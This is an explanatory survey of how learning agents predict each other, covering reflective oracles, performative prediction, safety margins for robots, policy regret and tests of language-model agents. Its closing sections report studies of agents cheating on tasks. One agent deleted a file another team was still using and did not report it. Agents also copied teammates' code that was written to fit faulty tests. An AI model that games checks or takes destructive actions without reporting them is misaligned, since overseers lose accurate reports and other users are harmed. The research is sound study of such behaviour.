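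For players who also care about future rounds, the proof uses the fact that their interests are almost exactly opposed. If both predict well, neither can expect to gain much from the rest of the match. But if one were nearly certain to play heads in the next round, the other could win that round, then toss a coin forever, and expect to gain more than that. So both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires ties that have probability zero.

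The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. Each payoff is changed by a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, and each player sees only its own payoffs. The players optimise perfectly, with any degree of patience, and may learn in any way from observed actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play doesn't come close to equilibrium. This holds even under a lenient standard for prediction, which lets a player make bad forecasts forever as long as its average squared error goes to zero.

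An outside observer may still find perfectly regular averages, as with the two cars that each waited 5/7 of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that read each other's code, because they don't learn from actions alone. And many games have equilibria without randomising. At the bridge, for example, two learners could settle into taking turns, and then each would predict the other perfectly. However, Foster and Young extend a weaker result to all finite games. If the payoffs vary by normally distributed amounts, any game has some chance of being enough like matching pennies for prediction to fail.

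### An oracle for programs that ask about themselves

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary component that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may also consult the oracle.

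Such questions can lead to a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability of outputting 1 is exactly p. Here p is 1/2. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the random answer is allowed.

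Suppose both cars at the bridge run the same program, which queries the oracle about whether the program itself waits with probability greater than 5/7. The program crosses if the answer is yes and waits otherwise. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the cars would never wait, and always answering no would be wrong too, because they would always wait. The only consistent oracle answers yes with probability 2/7, separately for each car. Each car then waits with probability exactly 5/7, and the pair play the mixed equilibrium.

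A reflective oracle can't determine whether a program will ever stop, so it doesn't contradict the limits that Turing and Rice proved. When a program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one of the possible outputs, and this assignment is the same for everyone who queries it.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one of them is limit-computable: a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, their program has tentative answers to the first k questions on a list, which it checks by running the relevant programs for k steps. If it finds no consistent way to extend the answers, it revises earlier ones. It revises each answer only finitely many times, but it doesn't indicate when an answer is final.

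### A set of policies that contains its own best replies

Programs that can toss coins and consult one such oracle can follow a set of policies that includes every policy an ordinary computer could follow. An agent can use a mixture of all the policies in this set as its beliefs about an unknown opponent, and the set contains both that mixture and an optimal reply to it. Agents with such beliefs therefore have a grain of truth about each other, even though they are equally powerful.

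Leike and colleagues inferred that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies when the agents know the game. Wyeth and colleagues found that Leike's group had neither explicitly constructed the required set of policies nor proved the claim, and had wrongly thought that every agent must know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supply the construction and the proof. In any computable repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players with these beliefs almost surely come to play close to an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails at random with about equal probability, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomise.

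The construction does not guarantee purity, meaning optimal replies that are deterministic. One policy in the set queries the oracle in round t for what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy is on that list, so in some round it takes an action that this policy never takes in that round. The optimal replies in the set randomise when actions are exactly tied, and the set need not contain a deterministic policy that can replace them.

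Wyeth and colleagues also explain why Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply. The set of policies is countable, so nobody can add arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. The restriction on payoffs matters little in practice, because a car stores its payoffs with finitely many digits anyway. The exact ties are harder to accept, because they arise from all the players consulting the same oracle, and two cars that each computed their own approximation would not generally produce them. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find a shared oracle hard to justify, except perhaps for members of one culture or parts of one mind.

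When the agents don't know the game, Bayesian agents can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two such agents play matching pennies. One keeps playing heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but neither ever tries, because each began with a strong belief that any deviation would earn it nothing from then on.

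Agents can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. Each agent draws one hypothesis about the world at random, according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If all the agents use Thompson sampling over the oracle-based set, then for every ε the probability that a given agent is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents don't know at first that other agents exist.

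This requires deliberate experiment. An agent that thinks the other car is equally likely to be patient or pushy would wait if it were maximising its payoff, since crossing carries a 40% chance of collision. With Thompson sampling, half the time it would treat the car as patient and cross.

### Agents that also predict themselves

In the work so far, an agent predicts everything except its own choices. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions, as part of the same world. Their prediction model, an alternative to reflective oracles, lets them reason consistently about worlds whose inhabitants use that same model. They give some probability to every computable world, and more to simpler ones.

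This changes what the agents do, as well as what they can foresee. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so each agent considers similarity more likely and treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent sure that it faces an exact copy expects 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so it cooperates. Under standard game theory it should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's. Philosophers dispute which reasoning is rational. At the bridge, an agent that treats its choice as evidence and picks a definite action expects −10 from crossing and −1 from waiting, so two copies would avoid a collision by always waiting, but neither would ever cross.

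When the grain-of-truth condition holds, these agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are correlated with the others'. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An outsider who used the ordinary equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma to predict these agents would expect them to defect, but they could cooperate.

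### What an agent can use before it acts

Strategic learners can come to predict each other if each one's beliefs allow for the others. These theorems guarantee that forecasts eventually become accurate, but not when, so an agent cannot use them to tell whether its forecast is good enough now. The oracle adds a further delay of unknown length, because an agent would have to work with guesses that may still change.

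The agent can't use the bound on total error to work out when its forecasts will be accurate enough. With a 1% cap on collisions, it needs forecasts accurate to about one percentage point. If the true policy has a prior weight w of 1/1,000, the bound allows about 35,000 forecasts with larger errors than that, compared with 345 for a tolerance of ten percentage points. If the agent halves a policy's prior weight for each extra bit in its program, a true policy with a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, raises the number to 3.5 million. The agent also doesn't know w, because it doesn't know which policy is the true one.

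The bad forecasts can also come late. Suppose the other car waits in the first 10,000 encounters and crosses in every one after that. This policy is computable, so it is in Leike and colleagues' set, and the agent will predict the car correctly from some point on. But after 10,000 waits, another wait is more likely under almost any sensible prior, so the agent crosses and learns the true policy only by colliding with the other car. An agent that never crosses may perfectly forecast what the other car does when the agent waits, but it learns nothing about what the car does when the agent sets off.

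Prediction fails most persistently in games where an agent needs it least. In Foster and Young's version of matching pennies, a player who chooses each move by tossing a coin has an expected loss per round of at most half the range of the random payoff changes, against any opponent. In the bridge example, a wrong forecast or no forecast leads to a much larger loss, because both cars would get far more from taking turns than their security level.

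## Whether acting on a prediction makes it false

An engineer records how much earlier than predicted cars reach the bridge, and uses conformal prediction to turn those errors into a safety margin of 1.2 seconds. With this margin, the agent crosses only when it has time to spare. Local drivers notice that it hangs back and speed up to get across first. They arrive earlier than the drivers in the recordings did, so the margin that used to cover 90% of cars now covers fewer. This change in the drivers' behaviour, caused by the agent's own change of policy, is called a policy-induced shift.

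The engineer could record the new behaviour and recalculate the margin. Whether the margin eventually settles depends on how strongly drivers react to it. Suppose each second of margin makes them arrive half a second earlier. Starting from the 1.2-second margin in use, successive recalculations give 1.8, 2.1 and 2.25 seconds, approaching 2.4. A 2.4-second margin is right for the behaviour it causes, because 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.4. If each second of margin makes drivers arrive a full second earlier, the required margin grows by 1.2 seconds with every recalculation and never settles.

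### Performative prediction

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that some forecasts influence events and still match them on average, but they did not show how to find such forecasts.

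Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank considers an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model again, as with the 2.4-second margin.

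They also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Let ε be the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. Retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, where β limits how quickly the slope of the loss function changes and γ is the least amount by which the loss function curves. If ε < γ/β, the distance shrinks every time and retraining converges to a single stable model. For a one-number forecast judged by squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition is that the data move less than the forecast does.

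Without such a limit, there may be no stable model. Suppose an event happens exactly when the forecast gives it a probability below one half. A forecast of 0 makes the event happen, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. That prevents the event, so retraining changes the forecast back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

Even here, a forecaster can be right on average by switching at random between values just above and just below one half, because the event then happens half the time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve this kind of accuracy, however abruptly people react, as long as they react only to the current forecast. The method runs an algorithm designed for forecasting against an adversary, then picks one of its past forecasting rules at random for each new case. After n rounds of practice, the remaining error is of order 1/√n.

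Such forecasts can still be nearly useless. Suppose drivers at the bridge always yield to a car that sets off decisively, and otherwise wait half the time. An agent that forecasts a 50% chance that the others will wait stays put, sees them wait half the time, and concludes that its forecast is perfect. It earns −0.5 per encounter. If it had forecast 100%, it would have crossed, the others would have waited as predicted, and it would have earned 3. Both forecasts are stable, and data collected under the first don't reveal the second. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) has an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available, though Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best one when reactions are weak and the loss function is well behaved.

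### Recalibrating after each deployment

In November 2025, two groups published ways to repair conformal prediction for robots whose neighbours react to them. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply retraining to the safety margin. The agent starts without a margin. The engineer records a batch of encounters, calculates a margin from the prediction errors, and deploys the agent with it, then repeats these steps until the margin barely changes.

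Their condition for convergence depends on two sensitivity constants, L₁ and L₂. They measure the distance between two patterns of behaviour as the smallest average shift in individual cases that would turn one pattern into the other (the Wasserstein distance). If two patterns are a distance d apart, the margins calculated from them differ by at most L₁d. If two margins differ by c, the resulting behaviours are at most L₂c apart. One full cycle therefore turns a distance of d into at most L₁L₂d. When L₁L₂ < 1, every cycle brings any two patterns closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem the process converges to exactly one stable pattern. In the bridge example, L₁ is 1 and L₂ is 0.5, so each cycle halves the distance.

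Binny and Dixit argue that L₁ is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This bound seems optimistic when only a few drivers react. If one car in ten starts arriving a second earlier and the rest don't change, the average shift is 0.1 seconds, but a margin meant to cover 95% of cars may have to grow by a second. In that case L₁ is at least 10, and L₂ would have to be below 0.1.

They move the margin only part of the way to its newly calculated value, to keep the cycle from overshooting. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes regularised retraining, which slows the changes for the same reason. Smaller steps help when drivers relax as the agent becomes more cautious, because the margin would otherwise swing between too wide and too narrow. If each widening instead makes drivers so much more aggressive that the next margin has to be wider still, smaller steps only slow the margin's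 growth.

In the simulations, vehicles started around a circle and drove toward goals roughly opposite their starting points. A run succeeded if the vehicle under test arrived within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided. With two vehicles, only one used a margin, and the target was for at most 15% of positions to fall outside the predicted regions. With three vehicles, all used margins, and the limit was 10%.

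| Method | Two vehicles: success | Two vehicles: outside region | Three vehicles: success | Three vehicles: outside region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | – | 24.5% | – |
| Calibrated once | 90.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 96.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained too | 97.0% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

A margin calibrated only once was far too wide with two vehicles, where some runs ended in deadlock, and far too narrow with three. An engineer therefore can't compensate for other agents' reactions simply by assuming that old data are always too optimistic.

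The reported gain of up to 9.6% is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points. It required retraining the predictor as well as recalibrating. Recalibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration with three vehicles, and when Binny and Dixit continued it past the stopping point, the margins started to change again. They concluded that the point where the margins had stabilized was unstable. A small change between two cycles is therefore weak evidence that the process has converged, and they report no estimates of L₁ or L₂ that would settle the question.

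The bigger limitation is that the guarantee applies only at the stable point. In the first cycle of the two-vehicle test, when the agent had no margin, 42.5% of runs ended in a collision, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

### Adding an allowance for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every deployment to be safe, including the early ones. They calculate a margin q from behaviour under the current policy, then add the most that the others could change their paths in response to the next policy:

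r′ = q + β × (change in policy).

Here r′ is the next margin, the change in policy is the largest difference between the old and new control inputs at any moment, and β limits how far the others' paths can move per unit of that difference.

This formula is circular, because the planner needs the margin to choose the new policy and the formula needs the new policy to set the margin. A computer can search for a margin that satisfies it. There is also a shortcut if the planner's policy never changes by more than a known multiple of the change in margin. Multiplying that number by β gives a constant κ, and the requirement becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|, where r is the current margin. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

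r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

In their quadcopter test, κ was 0.6 and the first margin was 8 metres. The recorded errors required a margin of only about 1.31 metres. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, which includes an allowance of 2.51 metres for the reaction to the change in margin. If the recorded errors instead exceed the current margin, the next margin has to be larger than those errors. For example, with a current margin of 1 metre and recorded errors of 1.2 metres, the next margin is 1.5 metres.

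If the planner can find a path that respects the new margin, the next deployment is safe with at least the chosen probability. As with other guarantees about a particular calibration set, this one has a small additional chance of failing because the recordings were unrepresentative.

They tested the method with a simulated car and a pedestrian who veers away as the car approaches, a reaction that the predictor left out. The target was for the predicted region to contain the pedestrian's path 90% of the time. The region met this target throughout, as the margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 metres. When they recalibrated without the allowance, the share of paths inside the region fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. With a single calibration, the margin stayed at about 0.54 metres and the region almost never contained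 the path.

In the other test, a quadcopter flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to about 1, and its score for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68. But none of the four methods compared led to a collision, including the one without the allowance. The other quadcopters had learned in training to avoid collisions and barely reacted to the changes in policy, so this test shows that the method can reduce an excessive margin but doesn't show whether the allowance prevents accidents.

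The convergence proof requires κ below 1/3. The quadcopter test used 0.6, but the margin still settled, perhaps because it was mostly shrinking. In the proof, apart from sampling noise, a step that shrinks the margin multiplies the error by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 for κ = 0.6. The limit of 1/3 comes from steps that widen the margin.

The method requires the engineer to know two things beforehand. One is a safe starting margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the agent may use. Physical limits could provide such a margin, but in a crowd it would be so wide that the robot could not move.

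The other is β, and a bound on it calculated from the equations of motion can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. If a difference between two paths can grow by 10% per step, it can grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. Estimating β instead, by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest reaction, adds another chance of error and means deploying policies whose safety is still uncertain.

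There may also be no useful β. A pedestrian who veers a little more when a car comes a little closer has one, but a driver at the bridge who either crosses or waits may not. The slightest change in the agent's acceleration could change that driver's decision and put their car at the opposite end of the bridge.

### Opponents who remember

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes people react smoothly instead of modelling what they want. Performative prediction also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same behaviour. An opponent with its own goals may react abruptly, and may treat the agent differently the second time because of what happened the first time.

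Regret, the usual measure of how well an agent has learned, is misleading against such opponents because it holds their actions fixed. Suppose a driver at the bridge crosses in the first encounter and then always does the opposite of what the agent did last time. If the agent always waits, the driver always crosses, and the agent earns 0. Crossing against those same actions would have earned −10 every time, so the agent's regret is zero. But if the agent had always crossed, it would have collided once and then earned 3 in every later encounter, for a total of 287 after 100 encounters.

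Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that counts this loss. Policy regret is the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned if the agent had played it from the start, with the opponent reacting to it, and what the agent actually earned. If uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) is the payoff in round t after the agent's actions x₁ to xₜ, policy regret over T rounds is

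max over y of Σ uₜ(y, …, y) − expected value of Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

In the example it is 287. The agent that always waits gets low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into making every alternative unattractive. Arora and colleagues note that an algorithm can do this, and that it is then "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Take any learner and some action that it plays in the first round with probability p > 0. Suppose the opponent makes the learner lose 1 in every later round if it played that action first, and nothing otherwise, whatever it does later. The learner's expected loss is then p in each later round, while always playing a different action would have led to no loss. If there are only two actions, the learner plays one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so an opponent can make it lose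 at least half the maximum on average. Ordinary regret is zero here too, because the learner's actions after the first round don't affect its losses.

### What a limited memory makes possible

The punishment works because the opponent remembers all of the agent's past actions. Arora and colleagues show that the agent can learn by playing in batches if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's last m actions. The agent repeats one action for τ rounds, where τ is greater than m, and gives the average payoff to an ordinary learning algorithm as though it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the repeated action, so the agent sees how the opponent would behave if the agent always played that action.

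With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, policy regret is then at most τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ, where R(J) is the ordinary algorithm's regret after J rounds. The second term comes from the misleading rounds at the start of each batch. Longer batches reduce it but leave the algorithm fewer batches to learn from. For algorithms whose ordinary regret is of order √J, the best batch length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Dekel and others proved in 2014 that no algorithm can improve on that order when the agent sees only its own payoffs.

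Learning at this rate is slow. With two actions and an opponent that remembers one round, the leading term of the bound takes about 78,000 rounds to fall below a tenth of the payoff range per round, which is 1.3 points at the bridge.

The forgetful driver at the bridge also shows why low policy regret doesn't guarantee safety. In a batch of ten crossings that follows a batch of waiting, the agent collides once and then earns 3 nine times, an average of 1.7. It will correctly learn to cross, but only by colliding first. An agent with a 1% cap on the chance of collision per crossing can't learn this way.

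In most real encounters, an agent makes a series of decisions as the situation changes. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to such games, where the opponent sees the agent's policy before choosing its own. Learning is still impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory. If the opponent's memory is limited but it can change how it reacts over time, the number of games needed to learn can grow exponentially with the length of each game.

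Even if the opponent has a short memory and a fixed way of reacting, the agent has too much to learn. The opponent could react completely differently to two nearly identical policies, so the agent may have to try every policy. With two actions, five possible situations and five steps per game, there are 2^25 deterministic policies, or about 34 million.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition they call consistency. If two of the agent's policies do the same thing in a given situation at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. Policy regret of order √T is then possible. This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) limit, which applies when the opponent's behaviour may change over time. Their algorithms use data efficiently but are computationally inefficient, because they must search the exponentially large set of policies.

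They consider consistency natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests, but such an opponent can be inconsistent even when it plays its best reply. For example, a driver who plans ahead may race for the bridge only if the agent will let them merge at the next junction. The driver would then respond differently at the bridge to two agent policies that are identical there but differ at the junction. The theory allows small inconsistencies, with a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of games.

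### How much reaction each guarantee can tolerate

| Method | What it promises | What it requires of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating once | Safety with a chosen probability | They don't react to changes in the agent's policy |
| Recalibrating repeatedly | The same, once the margin has settled | They react weakly enough that L₁L₂ < 1 |
| Adding an allowance | The same, in every deployment | They react smoothly, with a known bound |
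| Calibrated forecasts | Accuracy on average | They react only to the current forecast |
| Learning in batches | Nearly the average payoff of the best fixed action, eventually | They remember at most m rounds |
| Learning in games with several steps | Nearly the average payoff of the best policy, eventually | They have a limited memory and react in a fixed, consistent way |

An agent can't check the requirements in the right-hand column with recordings made under a single policy, however many it has. Someone has to vary the policy and watch what happens, or get the limit from another source.

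Physical limits are one source of guarantees that stay true when the agent acts on them. For example, the furthest a car can travel while the agent crosses a bridge does not depend on how the driver reacts to seeing the agent set off.

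## Whether tests of language-model agents predict what they do among others

An engineer usually has to try a new policy on other agents to find out how they react. Agents that run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, may be an exception. Anyone with a copy of such an agent can put it in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. If a language model drives the oncoming car at the bridge, a tester could run a copy through 10,000 simulated encounters, including some in which the agent sets off early or hesitates. The share of runs in which the copy waits would estimate q, and attestation could confirm that the car on the road has loaded the version the tester examined.

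Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point out that a language model given the same prompt behaves the same in a test as in a population, whereas people may behave differently in a laboratory. But in a population, much of an agent's prompt comes from the other agents, so a test predicts its behaviour only if the tester foresees what the others will show it.

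### How much depends on the model

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, gives an idea of how much an agent could gain from knowing which model its counterpart runs. One test counts how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

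The table gives some of the results. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
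| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Knowing the developer is not enough, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Each figure is an average over the scenarios, so a model could score 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the other 24.

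### Comparing agents without running them

Running every new model in every environment is expensive. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compare agents by the probabilities they give to actions that other agents have already taken. They use recordings from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each recorded step, they show the model the first observation and the last four steps, and compute the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded action. They then subtract the model's average from all its values to remove differences in overall confidence. The resulting 10,388 values, one for each recorded step, are the model's coordinates on a map. Two models are close together if they favour the same actions in the same situations.

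The method doesn't need a model of the environment. The probability of a whole run is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses, and the responses cancel out in a comparison of two agents. Let K be the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two agents give to a run. Fujikawa and colleagues estimate K as half the average number of steps times the squared distance on the map. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this estimate is at most

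Tε²(ε/4 + λ/2 + 3u),

plus a term for the difference in overall confidence. Here T is the maximum number of steps, ε is the largest difference between the logarithms of the two agents' probabilities for any action, and λ measures how far the recordings differ from the agents' own runs. The last quantity, u = √(ln(8/δ)/(2N)), shrinks as the number of recordings N grows.

If a tester has certified one model and wants to extend the certificate to its neighbour on the map, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any event's probability between the two agents to at most √(K/2). Extending the certificate to within one percentage point therefore requires K to be no more than 0.0002. For two very similar agents, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, runs of up to 50 steps, 500 recordings and δ = 0.05, the error bound is about 0.14. That is some 700 times too large, so a map like this can't transfer a certificate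 with a 1% cap.

The map is much better at showing which agents resemble each other. Fujikawa and colleagues measured K directly for all 28 pairs of eight models. The map ranked the pairs in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.95), although it typically overestimated K by a factor of 7.5. They then placed 100 models on a map and predicted each one's success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from the results of the other 99. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on model size.

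Models near each other on the map also acted alike. In ALFWorld, a model's action sequences were 0.88 standard deviations closer to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of the remaining models. When the five were instead the models with the most similar success rates, the difference was 0.65. The results were weaker in three other environments, and in one of them model size alone predicted success better than the map did.

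A counterpart may also run a tested model inside an untested harness, the surrounding program that decides what the model sees of the history and whether it plans before acting. Fujikawa and colleagues found that each added component shifts an agent's position on the map, and that the shifts roughly add up. The predicted and measured shifts for pairs of components had a median cosine of 0.90 on the benchmark τ-bench, where 1 means the same direction, but only 0.63 in ALFWorld.

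The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to text supplied by someone else. Providers of some commercial models don't reveal these, so all 100 models had publicly downloadable weights. A bigger limitation, for an agent that has to deal with others, is that ALFWorld has no other decision-makers. Two models can agree on every recorded household step and still react differently when another car pulls out in front of them.

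### Predicting a network from one agent

Baumann and Starnini studied agents that do respond to each other. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, for example 3 out of 10, and answered yes or no to sharing it. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. The others decided again whenever more of the accounts they followed had shared it, until a round brought no new shares.

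To predict the outcome, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have done so. They queried the model 200 times for each combination. Since an agent gets a new chance with every additional share, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If f is 0.2 for one contact and 0.5 for two, the probability that an agent has shared once two contacts have is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into an existing theory of how cascades spread through networks.

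The predictions closely matched the simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. They also explained why some posts spread differently from others. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with probability 0.82 if it supported gun ownership, but with probability at most 0.23 for each of the other three posts. The theory therefore predicts that, in a sparse network, the gun post will jump to about 73% of agents once 1.6% share it at the start, while the others will spread gradually.

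This success is not very surprising. The agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so f describes them completely. Even so, two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

The predictions failed when Baumann and Starnini ignored the number of contacts and used only the fraction that had shared. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. In a network where a few agents have very many contacts, ignoring this difference changed the predicted reach by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. The simplified prediction was usually too high, but for the gun post in the sparse network it was too low by up to 50 points, so a tester can't fix the error with a standard correction. Measuring the response in one large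 group, as some earlier studies did, generally gave even worse predictions.

The full measurement took about two million queries per post to cover two numbers, m and k. Real agents see far more than these two numbers. If an agent with ten contacts could also see which of them had shared, it could face 1,024 situations instead of 11.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that an agent can behave very differently in a team than when tested alone. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code, which failed that test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and Vaid counted an agent that did so as cheating.

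In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. These are results for one model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Someone who had tested this model only on its own would have expected a rate of 7%, which was off by a factor of 13 in a team where one cheat had got through.

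In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

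The effect carried over to new tasks, at least within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

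The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. After seeing just one, gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though 84 cases are too few to rule out a cheating rate of a few per cent. A tester also can't assume that a developer's other models will behave the same way. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

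All the tasks were programming problems that no honest agent could pass, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary work. Still, someone who knew what was in the record could have predicted the agents' behaviour in a team. When gpt-5.6-luna could see an accepted cheat, it behaved almost as consistently as it did alone, but in the opposite direction. As with the number of contacts in the cascades, it is hard to know beforehand which details to include in the test, and few testers would have thought to vary a sentence about how work gets accepted.

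### When the agent has only records

An agent often has no copy of its counterparts, only records of what they did. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested whether language models can predict the next state of the world from such records. One of their two settings was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. The Diplomacy records came from games between people who could not negotiate.

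The prediction has two parts, what the other players will order and what the board will look like as a result. To separate them, Ni and colleagues gave the models either everyone's orders or only one player's. The table shows how often the predicted board was completely right:

| Method | Everyone's orders known | Only one player's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% |
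| The same model, in phases when units move and fight | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol, without such training | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Assuming that the known orders succeed and nobody else acts | 51.1% | 7.7% |

The trained model had learned the rules of the game fairly well but had learned very little about the other players. In the phases when units move and fight, it did no better than assuming the others do nothing, an assumption that was right 1.9% of the time. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

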